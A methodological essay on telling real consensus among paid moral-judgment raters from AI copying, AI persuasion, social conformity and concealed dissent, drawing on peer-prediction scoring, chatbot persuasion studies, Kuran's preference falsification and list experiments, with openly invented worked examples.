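Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, offer a way to detect copied AI answers to multiple-choice questions. It belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score a rater by comparing their answers with other raters' answers instead of a key. For yes/no questions, it works as follows:

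1. The project puts the questions to an AI and sorts them into piles by its answer.
2. Within each pile, it calculates how often a rater agrees with other raters on the same question.
3. It then pairs the rater's answer to one question with another rater's answer to a different question from the same pile, and calculates how often those match.
4. The rater's score is the first rate minus the second, averaged over the piles in proportion to their size.

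$$S = P(\text{match on the same question}) - P(\text{match on different questions})$$

A rater who copies the AI gives the same answer to every item in a pile, so their score is zero whichever questions the project pairs up. People who read the items notice things that other people notice and the AI misses, so they agree more often when they are answering the same question than when they are answering different ones, and their scores are positive.

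Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 3,459 social media comments that workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 comparisons between chatbot replies. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters who copied a language model, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater when the copied model was GPT-4. A useless method would give 0.50.

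| Labels | Plain agreement with other raters | Peer prediction without the AI piles | Peer prediction with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred reply | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Sorting by the AI's answers helped most with preferences and only slightly with the other labels. The method works best when the project uses the same model the cheaters used. If the project doesn't know which model that was, Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with several candidate models and keeping each rater's lowest score.

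They treat raters as interchangeable and do not test what happens to sincere dissenters. An invented example shows that this depends on what else the dissenters believe. Suppose the AI answers "not wrong" to 100 stories, 20 of which contain comforting lies. Most raters accept the lies but think ten of the other stories describe something wrong. The remaining 12.5% of raters object to all 20 lies.

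If these dissenters also object to the same ten stories as everyone else, their average score is 0.175, the same as the majority's. If they object only to the lies and accept the other ten, their score drops to about 0.005, while the majority's is about 0.15. On this score alone, the dissenters look like raters who copied the AI. The method can therefore penalise people who hold a coherent minority view, particularly if they share few of the majority's other judgments.

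A second check, comparing the dissenters' answers with the AI's, would help to clear them. They contradict the AI on 20 of the 100 stories, while a rater who copied the same model contradicts it on hardly any. A project should compare a flagged rater's answers with those of several models before removing anyone, and should report the minority share with and without the flagged raters. A low score is weak evidence against any one person, because some of the original raters in the tests also scored below the average cheater.

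The method needs many answers from each rater, so it can't be used in the invented example, where each rater answered one question. The workers in the two test datasets judged an average of 73 comments and about 180 comparisons. The simulated cheaters also copied models from 2023 and 2024. A newer model whose answers reflect more of what people notice would leave less for the score to measure.

### What seeing other people's answers does

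Some interfaces show raters how earlier raters answered, which may reduce dissent whether or not AI is involved. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how such information affects the diversity of answers in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them to estimate six facts, such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw nothing, the group's average, or all 12 estimates, depending on the question.

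When students saw other people's estimates, the spread of their answers fell substantially. The groups' collective estimates did not become significantly more accurate, but the students became more confident. When students did not see others' estimates, the spread hardly changed over the five rounds, so repeated questioning alone doesn't explain the convergence. Pressure to conform, at least in any obvious form, doesn't explain it either, because the students sat in separate cubicles, could not talk to each other, and earned money only for accurate answers.

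Other people's estimates are useful evidence about how many murders occurred, but it is less clear that a majority view is evidence about whether a lie is wrong. Lorenz and colleagues expected herding to be even stronger for opinions, but they didn't test this. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that social influence's effect on accuracy depends partly on how the first estimates are distributed. Their finding concerns accuracy, which has no clear equivalent for contested moral questions, rather than the loss of diversity.

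In the Zurich experiment, the students' first estimates seemed less varied when they expected the group to see them, mainly on the questions about crime. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people were uneasy about standing out. A labelling project should therefore display the majority answer from an earlier cohort and keep current raters' answers private. Otherwise, some dissenters may moderate their answers before seeing anyone else's.

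### A four-arm experiment

If raters in the second cohort saw both an AI suggestion and the earlier majority answer, comparing the cohorts can't show which influence reduced dissent. A project can separate the two effects by randomly assigning new raters to see only the suggestion, only the majority answer, both or neither. Suppose 1,000 new raters in each arm answer the question about the dying relative, and the AI suggestion and the earlier majority answer are both "not wrong". The dissent rates are invented.

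| | No AI suggestion | AI suggestion | Effect of the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier majority hidden** | 12% | 8% | −4 points |
| **Earlier majority shown** | 9% | 6% | −3 points |
| **Effect of the majority** | −3 points | −2 points | |

On average, the AI suggestion lowers dissent by 3.5 points and the earlier majority lowers it by 2.5. The interaction is the difference between the majority's effect with the suggestion and its effect without it:

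$$(6 - 8) - (9 - 12) = +1$$

Together, the suggestion and the majority lower dissent by 6 points, one less than the 7-point sum of their separate effects. The suggestion removes a third of the dissent in both rows, and the majority removes a quarter in both columns, so there is no interaction in proportional terms. The second influence removes fewer points because fewer dissenters remain, so the one-point difference doesn't necessarily mean that one influence weakens the other. A project should decide in advance whether to measure the interaction in points or proportions.

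The standard error of the interaction is about 1.8 points, using the fourth section's formula extended to all four arms. The standard error of each average effect is half that. The 95% interval for the suggestion's effect runs from a fall of about 1.8 points to one of 5.2, and the interval for the majority's effect runs from 0.8 to 4.2, so both exclude zero. The interval for the interaction runs from −2.5 to 4.5, so we can't tell from this experiment whether there is an interaction. Detecting an interaction of one point with 80% power would take about 25,000 raters per arm, so the two average effects should be enough for most projects.

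Several details of the design affect what the results mean:

- The project should assign raters to arms, rather than assigning items. Someone who has seen several AI suggestions may guess what the AI would say about the next item.
- Some items should be ones on which a model really does answer "wrong". If raters follow suggestions, dissent should rise on these items. If it falls there too, some other feature of the display may be responsible.
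- A further arm could show the same suggestion without saying where it came from. Comparing it with the AI arm would show whether raters respond to the AI label or to any suggestion.

Random assignment doesn't remove raters who secretly submit chatbot answers. If 20% of every arm did so, and the chatbots always answered "not wrong", the 12% dissent in the arm without information would mean 15% dissent among the people who answered for themselves. The suggestion's effect on those people would be 5 points instead of 4. To estimate how many raters submit chatbot answers, a project could randomly assign half of the arm without information to supervised sessions. Higher dissent under supervision would be evidence that some unsupervised raters submitted AI answers. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because supervision may itself discourage dissent.

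The experiment shows how AI suggestions can affect raters' answers, but how much they contributed to the original fall in dissent also depends on how many of the second cohort saw them. In the fifth section's example, the change in the mix of raters would by itself have lowered dissent from 12.5% to 8.75%. If half of the second cohort had seen AI suggestions, and these had removed a third of the remaining dissent in that half, total dissent would have fallen to 7.3%, the level observed. Other combinations of causes would fit equally well, so the project needs a record of what each rater saw on the screen.

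## Checking whether AI use outside the task changed raters' moral views

Even if the rating interface shows no AI suggestions, a rater may have talked to a chatbot about a dying parent the month before. Before researchers blame outside AI use for a fall in dissent, they need evidence that such conversations can change moral views and a way to estimate how much their own raters' views changed as a result.

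### Persuasion and homogenization

*Persuasion* moves the average view, while *homogenization* narrows the spread of views. Either can happen without the other. Suppose five raters score a comforting lie from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (very wrong), and a score of 6 or 7 counts as dissent.

| | Scores | Average | Gap between highest and lowest | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
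| After persuasion alone | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| After homogenization alone | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Persuasion and homogenization can both make a dissenter disappear, so a project can't tell them apart from the minority share. Yes/no questions don't help, because the share of raters who answer "wrong" determines both the average and the spread. The project needs some anchor items with graded answers to separate the two effects.

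A chatbot that gives everybody the same advice may cause both. If it draws each person a fraction λ of the way towards one position *T*, a score of *x* becomes

$$x' = x + \lambda\,(T - x)$$

The average moves towards *T*, and the spread shrinks by the fraction λ. But if people use chatbots that take different positions, or one that mostly agrees with whoever is typing, their views may stay as varied as before or become more varied. Evidence that chatbots persuade people therefore doesn't establish that they make people's views more alike.

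### Experiments on moral persuasion

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. One argued from deontology, the view that morality is a matter of following rules such as not harming people, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one with the best overall outcome. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and then judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone again.

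In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better outcome, so the two principles conflict. In the other half it would not, so both principles reject the act. If *a* is the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the principles agree, and *c* is the share they reject when the principles conflict, the scores are

$$U = a - c, \qquad D = \frac{c}{1-U}$$

where *U* is the utilitarian inclination and *D* the deontological one. Someone who rejects 90% of the acts in the first case and 40% in the second scores 0.5 on *U* and 0.8 on *D*. Lyu and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 274 Americans, including a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot.

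*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 people aged 19 to 28 with 74 people aged 65 to 83. Everyone judged two dilemmas about killing one person to save five from a runaway trolley. One involved switching the trolley to another track, and the other involved pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Participants then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and judged again.

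In a third study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate the immorality of everyday misdeeds on a nine-point scale. Participants discussed four of the misdeeds with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and another four with a chatbot that avoided moral talk.

| Experiment | Effect straight afterwards | Effect at the last follow-up | Did it measure spread? |
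|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, first | The two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian | 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks | Published standard deviations but did not test them |
| Lyu and colleagues, second | Each chatbot raised its own principle's score, by 0.77 (deontological) and 0.67 (utilitarian) standard deviations over the control group | No follow-up | Published standard deviations but did not test them |
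| Tamura and colleagues | 32.31% reversed their judgment about the switch and 36.92% about the footbridge | No follow-up | No |
| Teng and colleagues | Ratings became 1.25 points stricter or 0.50 points more lenient, as the chatbot intended | 1.48 and 0.67 points after about two weeks | Published standard deviations but did not test them |

Over two weeks, the gap between the groups shrank by about two-fifths for deontology and a quarter for utilitarianism, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. The remaining gap is still large for the effect of one session. The effect also seemed to extend to political views. People who had talked to the deontological chatbot became more deontological, and this shift was linked to less support for policies the chatbot had not discussed, such as mandatory vaccination.

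The standard deviations in the first experiment suggest that moral views diverged rather than homogenized. Within the group that used the utilitarian chatbot, the standard deviation of utilitarian scores rose from 0.78 to 0.95, and then to 1.05 at the follow-up. In the other group, the standard deviation of deontological scores hardly changed (0.87, 0.84 and 0.94). Across both groups, the standard deviation of deontological scores rose from about 0.82 before the conversations to 1.10 afterwards, because the chatbots moved the two groups' scores further apart. *D* has no value for someone who always gives the utilitarian answer, so these figures leave out that end of the range. Lyu and colleagues excluded one such person from the first experiment and four from the second.

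The reversal rates in the trolley study are also compatible with growing diversity, because the argument always opposed the person's first answer. At the start, 65% approved of using the switch and 27% approved of pushing the man. If both sides were equally likely to reverse, approval would have moved to about 55% and 44%. Opinion would then have been more evenly divided on both dilemmas, with more people holding the minority view on the footbridge.

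Persuasion probably doesn't explain all of these reversals. The study had no control group, and people reverse about 14% of such judgments within a week without hearing any argument, as the second section showed. Older people reversed more often than younger people (39% against 23% for the switch), but the overall age difference in reversals was not quite significant.

In the Hong Kong study, researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for leniency if a participant's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. These instructions led the chatbot to pull ratings towards the middle from both sides, which looks like homogenization. Regression to the mean would also move ratings towards the middle, although Teng and colleagues report that a separate analysis ruled it out.

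Asking raters whether AI has influenced them is unlikely to work. Teng and colleagues' participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. In the trolley study, how difficult people found a judgment predicted whether they would reverse it, but their trust in AI and previous use of chatbots did not.

All of these researchers set out to challenge or steer people, so their results show what AI can do to moral judgments rather than what ordinary use does. In the *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) experiment, conversations with a standard model barely changed people's opinions. The positions in the model's replies shifted much more, by an average of 1.2 points on a rating scale, mostly towards the user's side. A chatbot that shifts towards each user's position would do little to make users' views more alike.

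### Whether conversations make people more alike

Few studies directly measure the spread of people's values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured how far each participant's values were from the average of the others in their group. Soon after participants talked with ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, the spread didn't differ significantly from a baseline group's. At a later measurement, it had fallen by 7.6% to 22.4% in the chatbot groups and risen by 11.5% in the baseline group. The difference from baseline was significant for ChatGPT and Gemini but not for Claude.

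A study that stopped after the first measurement would have missed this narrowing. But part of the contrast comes from a rise in the baseline group, which may have been due to chance. The researchers describe the value profiles as less varied in magnitude but not more similar, so people may have given less extreme scores.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) found that people's answers to policy questions changed after they talked to a language model, but the gap between supporters of different parties did not shrink. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on another. These averages ignore the direction of each person's change, so they include some ordinary inconsistency. The gap between parties changed by +0.03, whereas it narrowed by 0.31 in deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss the same questions with each other.

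### The lock-in hypothesis

A single conversation may be too short to make people's views alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers a longer process, in which developers train chatbots on what people write, the chatbots repeat those views to their users, and the users' next messages become training data. The paper defines "lock-in" as a state in which one set of beliefs has become dominant and persistent, while the alternatives have shrunk or vanished.

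Their mathematical model has *N* participants, one chatbot and *N* − 1 users, who all try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy observations and also hears the chatbot's estimate. The chatbot knows only what the users tell it. It gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the chatbot's opinion a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other party's opinion as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

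$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The cause is double counting. Users treat the chatbot as an independent source, although it partly repeats their own earlier opinions. Each round trip through the chatbot multiplies the weight of the shared opinion by the left-hand side of the inequality. If that side exceeds 1, the weight grows exponentially, while new observations arrive at a steady rate and matter less and less. With 100 users, this happens when both weights in the inequality are only slightly above 0.1.

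Having millions of users does not necessarily make the threshold easy to pass, because people give each voice less weight in a larger crowd, as Qiu and colleagues point out. If the chatbot simply averaged its users, giving each a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, which means that users would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves.

The model also assumes there is a correct answer that people can observe, so its result about false beliefs doesn't carry over to contested moral questions, although repeated opinions could still drown out new ones. Users in the model never talk to each other, and the chatbot has no outside information. Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with a small language model playing 100 people. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics, but this is evidence about how language models behave in such a loop,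 not about how people do.

### The test on real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations over 12 months from 167,062 users of a website that gave access to ChatGPT. A program extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with broader clusters above specific concepts. The main analysis used only the most value-laden 2.5%, which concern morality, politics or religion.

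To measure how varied a set of concepts is, they drew pairs at random and found the smallest cluster that contained both. If |*T*| is the number of concepts in the whole tree and |*T*ᵤᵥ| the number in the cluster shared by concepts *u* and *v*, *lineage diversity* is

$$D_{\text{lineage}} = 1 - \frac{\log E\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

where *E* is the average over pairs. The score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if every pair shared a cluster of 1,000. Unlike entropy, it doesn't treat two closely related concepts as entirely different.

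However, closely related pairs dominate the average. If 1% of the pairs in that tree were identical and the rest unrelated, the score would be only 0.33. The score depends heavily on how often people repeat common concepts, and a rare concept could vanish with hardly any effect on it. This is also a good reason to remove conversations that reuse a template, as the researchers did with 97,809 of them.

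Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Diversity across all concepts fell for both models.

They then tested whether the trend bent downwards on the day the website switched to an updated model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests the update was responsible. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three updates they could test, although other measures gave a different result for one of them.

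The overall trends could reflect a change in who was using the website, which is the composition effect described in the fifth section. Users averaged only five conversations each, so the later messages came largely from different people. To reduce this problem, Qiu and colleagues compared each person's messages before and after the updates among the most active 1% of users. All six estimates, based on different measures or selections of the data, pointed to lower diversity, but only two were significant, and the main measure was not one of them (*p* = 0.07). The estimates also draw on many of the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent estimates would be.

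Even a clear result would not have shown a loss of moral dissent, because the study measures which concepts appear in people's messages, not what people conclude about them. Someone who calls euthanasia murder and someone who calls it a right both mention euthanasia. Lineage diversity might not change even if everyone in the first group came to agree with the second, and it could fall just because people had started using chatbots for fewer kinds of work. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage.

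### How varied AI answers have become

Chatbots are more likely to make people's views alike if they tell everyone the same thing. Wright and colleagues used their method for comparing samples, described in the third section, to compare 27 language models from late 2022 to 2025 with ordinary web search. They gave every model 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics and calculated the effective number of distinct claims in the answers.

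Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in every model family except Qwen, but none gave answers as varied as the first 40 pages of Google search results. The search results contained an effective 3,110 claims per topic, at least 18.7% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most varied model. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a news item about the study, reports that GPT-5 is at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but GPT-5's count is 15.7% lower.

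Letting a model consult web pages before it answered raised the effective number of claims by about 657, from a typical 940. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit of consulting the web could disappear if AI-written text comes to dominate it.

These figures describe factual and other claims, and many different claims about euthanasia can still support the same verdict. They also pool the answers to 200 requests, whereas a person who asks once reads one answer. For a project comparing cohorts, the main lesson is that AI exposure differed between 2023 and 2026. Researchers should ask raters which chatbots they used, when, how often, and whether they discussed moral or personal questions with them.

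### Randomised access, rollouts and outages

The most reliable way to study outside AI use is to vary it at random. A project could ask raters its anchor items when they sign up, give a random half of them a chatbot subscription, and ask the same items again several months later. The project can't make raters use the subscription or stop the others from buying one, so it should compare everyone it gave a subscription with everyone it didn't, whether or not they used a chatbot.

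Suppose 70% of the first half became regular users, compared with 40% of the second, and dissent ended up 1.5 points lower in the first half. If the offer affected dissent only by changing AI use, the effect on the people whose use it changed would be

$$\frac{1.5}{0.70-0.40} = 5 \text{ points}$$

Detecting a difference of 1.5 points would take about 7,200 raters in each half, because the offer would not change most people's behaviour. Some countries may have few people left who could start using AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults reported using AI daily. Paying a random group to stop for a while may be more practical there, but it would answer a different question, whether views drift back.

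Trials of this kind usually last only weeks, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), and people may behave differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations. In the trial behind *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly varied the topic and whether people typed or spoke. Since every group used ChatGPT, comparing the groups can't show the effect of using it versus not using it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up with participants a year after an experiment that had included five weeks of assigned daily use. A labelling project could copy this long follow-up, though people choose their own AI use once the assigned weeks are over.

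A *staggered rollout*, in which a company releases a product in some places before others, can replace random assignment. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses the delay to estimate the tool's effects. If a chatbot or a major new feature reached one country late, a project with raters in several countries could estimate its effect on their moral views in the same way. Eleven weeks may be too short for moral views to change much, and any other event that changed views in only one of the countries during the gap would distort the result.

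Outages and bans remove access to AI suddenly. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, Italian programmers became less likely to release software during the first two business days, then quickly recovered. Such a short interruption is a poor test of whether AI use changed raters' moral views, because the effects of a single session lasted at least two weeks in the experiments above. It is a better test of whether raters were submitting a chatbot's answers, the problem discussed in the previous section. Raters had probably been doing so if dissent jumped on the day the chatbot went down and fell back when it returned.

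### Comparing heavy and light users

Most projects will have to study the AI use their raters chose for themselves. The usual method is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose the invented project asks its first cohort about the dying relative again after a year, and all 1,000 raters reply. Half were already heavy chatbot users in the first round.

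| | First round | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 heavy users | 12% "wrong" | 6% "wrong" | −6 points |
| 500 light users | 13% "wrong" | 11% "wrong" | −2 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −4 points |

If the heavy users would have changed as the light users did had they used AI less, then heavy use lowered dissent among heavy users by 4 percentage points. It would account for 2 points of the whole cohort's 4-point fall, from 12.5% to 8.5%.

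The estimate is also imprecise. If 50 heavy users switched to "not wrong" and 20 to "wrong", while 30 light users switched to "not wrong" and 20 to "wrong", the 95% interval would run from a rise of 0.3 points to a fall of 8.3 points. With graded items, the project can do the same calculation on the standard deviation of the scores to see whether heavy users also became more alike.

Subtracting the first-round figures removes any lasting difference between the groups, such as the one-point gap at the start, but not a difference in how their views were changing for other reasons. Heavy users may be younger, or more likely to have moved to a city, and their views on honesty might have loosened faster than other people's even without chatbots. If the project has answers from earlier rounds, it can check whether the groups' views were already diverging before the heavy users took up AI. Parallel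 trends in the past would make it more believable that the groups would have changed at the same rate without AI, but they can't prove it for the year in question.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week trial that illustrates the problem. The kind of chatbot use people were randomly assigned had no significant effect on their outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

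Self-selection biases the comparison further if the project regroups raters by their current AI use in each round. Suppose AI has no effect and some unrelated cause reduces dissent by about a third in both groups, leaving 41 dissenters among the heavy users and 44 among the light users. If 11 dissenting heavy users then became light users, and 11 light users who don't dissent became heavy users, the groups would have 30 and 55 dissenters, which match the percentages in the table. The project should therefore group raters by their AI use in the first round and keep those groups fixed.

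Spillover can hide a real effect, because AI also reaches light users through friends and colleagues who use chatbots and through articles it helped to write. If AI indirectly caused the 2-point fall among light users, the full effect on heavy users was 6 points and the method has understated it by a third. If AI lowered dissent equally in both groups, the estimate would be zero even though AI had caused the entire fall. Comparing whole countries or communities that gained access at different times reduces this problem, because most everyday contact stays within them, but it leaves few units to compare, however many raters each one contains.

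The previous section's check, which uses items on which chatbots give the minority answer, also works here. If AI use is changing people's views, heavy users' dissent should rise on those items and fall on the others, relative to light users' dissent. A general loosening of views among the kind of people who like chatbots would be unlikely to produce both changes.

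## Telling real consensus from silenced dissent

In the invented example, recruitment accounted for about 3.5 points of the fall in dissent. The remaining 1.7 points amount to about 17 raters in every 1,000. These raters may have come to accept comforting lies, or they may still think such lies wrong but answer "not wrong". The labels would be identical in both cases, so a project needs new evidence to distinguish persuasion from silence. The kind of evidence it needs depends on why people hide their views.

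### Two theories of concealment

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called one such process the *spiral of silence*. According to AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence*, the idea came from the West German election of 1965, when the two main parties were level in voters' stated intentions but expectations about who would win swung sharply. She attributed the gap to changes in how people perceived the climate of opinion. Her theory, first published in 1974, is that people fear isolation and watch which views seem to be gaining ground. Those who feel outnumbered say less, which makes their view look rarer than it is, so more of the people who hold it go quiet.

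A spiral of silence requires people to have some idea of what others think. Raters usually work alone, so a spiral is unlikely to develop within a single cohort. It could develop across cohorts if each new cohort saw the previous majority's answers.

The economist Timur Kuran developed a more exact theory to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. In September 1977, for example, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, 16 months before he fell. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguishes a person's private preference, which is the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the public preference they convey to others. *Preference falsification* means conveying a public preference that differs from the private one. In his model, a person with private preference *x* chooses the public position *y* that gives the highest value of

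$$V(y \mid x) = R(y) + N(y \mid x)$$

Here *R* is the reputational benefit of taking position *y* in public, which grows with the number of people who support *y*. *N* is the value of keeping one's integrity, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. The person ignores their effect on the political outcome because one voice hardly changes it.

The model suits paid raters because one label hardly changes a dataset. Suppose a project pays a bonus whenever a rater's answer matches that of another rater chosen at random. If 12.5% of raters dissent, a dissenter earns the bonus 12.5% of the time by answering honestly and 87.5% of the time by answering "not wrong". Honesty therefore costs a dissenter 75% of the bonus on average. If dissent falls to 7.3%, the cost rises to about 85%, so each dissenter who switches to "not wrong" makes honesty more expensive for the rest.

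The same private views can support more than one level of public dissent. Suppose that 125 people in every cohort of 1,000 object to the comforting lie. Of these, 73 always say so, while the other 52 say so only if they expect at least 10% of raters to agree. If the project tells new raters that 12.5% of the last cohort dissented, all 125 will speak up and the figure will stay at 12.5%. If it mistakenly reports 8%, the 52 will keep quiet and dissent will drop to 7.3%. Accurately reporting 7.3% will then keep dissent at that level in the next cohort, while a single report of 11% would restore it to 12.5%. Kuran explains sudden revolutions in much the same way: a small shock leads some people to reveal opposition they had hidden, which leads others to do the same.

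Kuran's *Now out of Never*, an article on the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, argues that people who hid their opposition misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Econlib's *Why does the adult world seem a lot like high school?* adds, in a passage on his theory, that preference falsification corrupts public discussion and therefore human knowledge. Silence can thus turn into real agreement, because people who never hear an objection are less likely to be persuaded by it, and hidden dissent may disappear before a project looks for it.

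### What a paid rater has to lose

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, set out when survey respondents will conceal an answer. *Sensitivity bias* is the difference between the share of people who give an answer when asked directly and the share for whom it is true, where the sensitivity of the question causes the difference. In their theory, it occurs only if a respondent

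1. has some person or group in mind while answering, which may be the respondent's own conscience;
2. thinks that this person or group could work out the answer;
3. believes that they prefer a particular answer;
4. expects a cost, such as embarrassment, lost money or violence, for failing to give it.

All four conditions can hold for a paid rater. The client can read the answers, which the project stores under the rater's code. Loaded instructions can reveal which answer the client prefers, for example by listing comforting lies among harmless kindnesses. A rater who dissents may lose an agreement bonus or have work rejected, which can mean no pay and a worse record when applying for other jobs.

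Dissent can also go unrecorded because the survey has no answer option for it. A rater might think the comforting lie is wrong only if the dying person has asked for the truth, but can't say so on a yes/no question. If the rater picks "not wrong", the dataset loses that view, even though nobody was afraid to express it. Promising anonymity won't recover the view, but adding an "it depends" option or a comment box might.

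Concealment in surveys is usually modest. Blair and colleagues collected 264 experiments on topics that researchers expected people to misreport, and concluded that the bias is typically below 10 percentage points. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a later list of corrections, direct questions understated the sensitive answer by an average of 3.5 points where researchers expected underreporting. The average was 8.4 points for vote selling, while the bias for attitudes to gay and lesbian people was indistinguishable from zero.

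These figures come from survey respondents, whose pay rarely depends on their answers, so they are only a rough guide to paid raters. An average in percentage points can also make concealment within a small minority look minor. If 12% of raters objected to the lie and 3.5% of all raters hid their objection, that would be 29% of the objectors.

Asking people whether they conceal their views gives a much less useful figure. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* reports interviews with 1,452 students at two American universities, in which 88% said they had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they did to succeed socially or academically. Someone who did so once counts the same as someone who does it every day, so the figure doesn't show how many people misreport their view on any one question.

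### Removing the pressure for some raters

If concealment requires all four conditions, a project can test for it by removing one of them for a random half of its raters. Stronger anonymity removes the second condition, and pay that doesn't depend on agreement removes the fourth. For example, the project could promise that half full payment for every completed anchor item, with no bonus for agreeing and no rejections based on the answers. If dissent is 7.3% under the ordinary terms and 12% under the new ones, the difference is evidence that the ordinary terms suppress dissent.

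About 615 raters in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But if concealment accounted for all 1.7 points that recruitment left unexplained, dissent would return only to 9.0%, and detecting that smaller difference would take about 4,100 raters per group.

A project that tests anonymity and pay together should not add their separate effects. Suppose each alone raises dissent by 4.7 points. If both work by breaking the same chain of four conditions, using them together should also raise dissent by about 4.7 points, because each prompts the same hidden dissenters to come forward.

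Anonymity can reveal hidden dissent only if raters believe in it. People who have worked for years under an account number may suspect that a client can trace their answers. If anonymous raters answer the same way as the other group, they could have had nothing to hide, or they could have distrusted the promise of anonymity. A project should ask raters afterwards who they think could see their answers. It should also give both groups some plain factual questions to check whether anonymity made raters careless, because careless answers would look like hidden dissent.

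True anonymity also conflicts with the earlier advice to store every answer under a rater's code. The project could collect the anonymous group's anchor answers without codes and ask for only a few broad background traits, such as religious observance. It could not follow those raters over time, but it could still compare groups.

### List experiments

A *list experiment* lets people reveal a view without anyone learning who holds it. Suppose a project gives one random group of raters four actions: reading a partner's messages, keeping cash found in a taxi, eating meat, and arriving late at a wedding. Raters say how many of the four are wrong, but not which ones. A second random group gets the same list plus a fifth action, lying to a dying relative to comfort them. If the average count is 1.80 in the first group and 1.92 in the second, the difference of 0.12 means an estimated 12% of raters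 think the lie is wrong, compared with only 7.3% who said so when asked directly.

The difference of 4.7 points looks like hidden dissent, but the estimate is very imprecise. With 1,000 raters in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 in the counts, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.9^2}{1000} + \frac{0.9^2}{1000}} \approx 0.040$$

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 4% to 20%. It contains the 7.3% from the direct question, so the project hasn't shown that anyone hid their view. It also contains 9.0%, the level that would have remained if recruitment alone had caused the fall.

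Each list group would need roughly 5,700 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4.7-point difference, even if the direct figure were exact. If the direct figure still came from 1,000 raters, its sampling error would raise that to about 7,600. Detecting 1.7 points of hidden dissent would take about 44,000 raters per group, again if the direct figure were exact.

List experiments are imprecise because only half the raters see the sensitive item, and raters' views on the other items add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that for a trait held by half of 2,000 people, a list estimate has about 14 times the variance of a direct question. On the invented question, the ratio would be about 48, because direct estimates of small shares are more precise. They also find that an experiment with 1,000 people in total has an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if it exceeds 16 points. If 12% of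 raters object to the lie, the bias could be at most 12 points, even if all of them concealed their objection.

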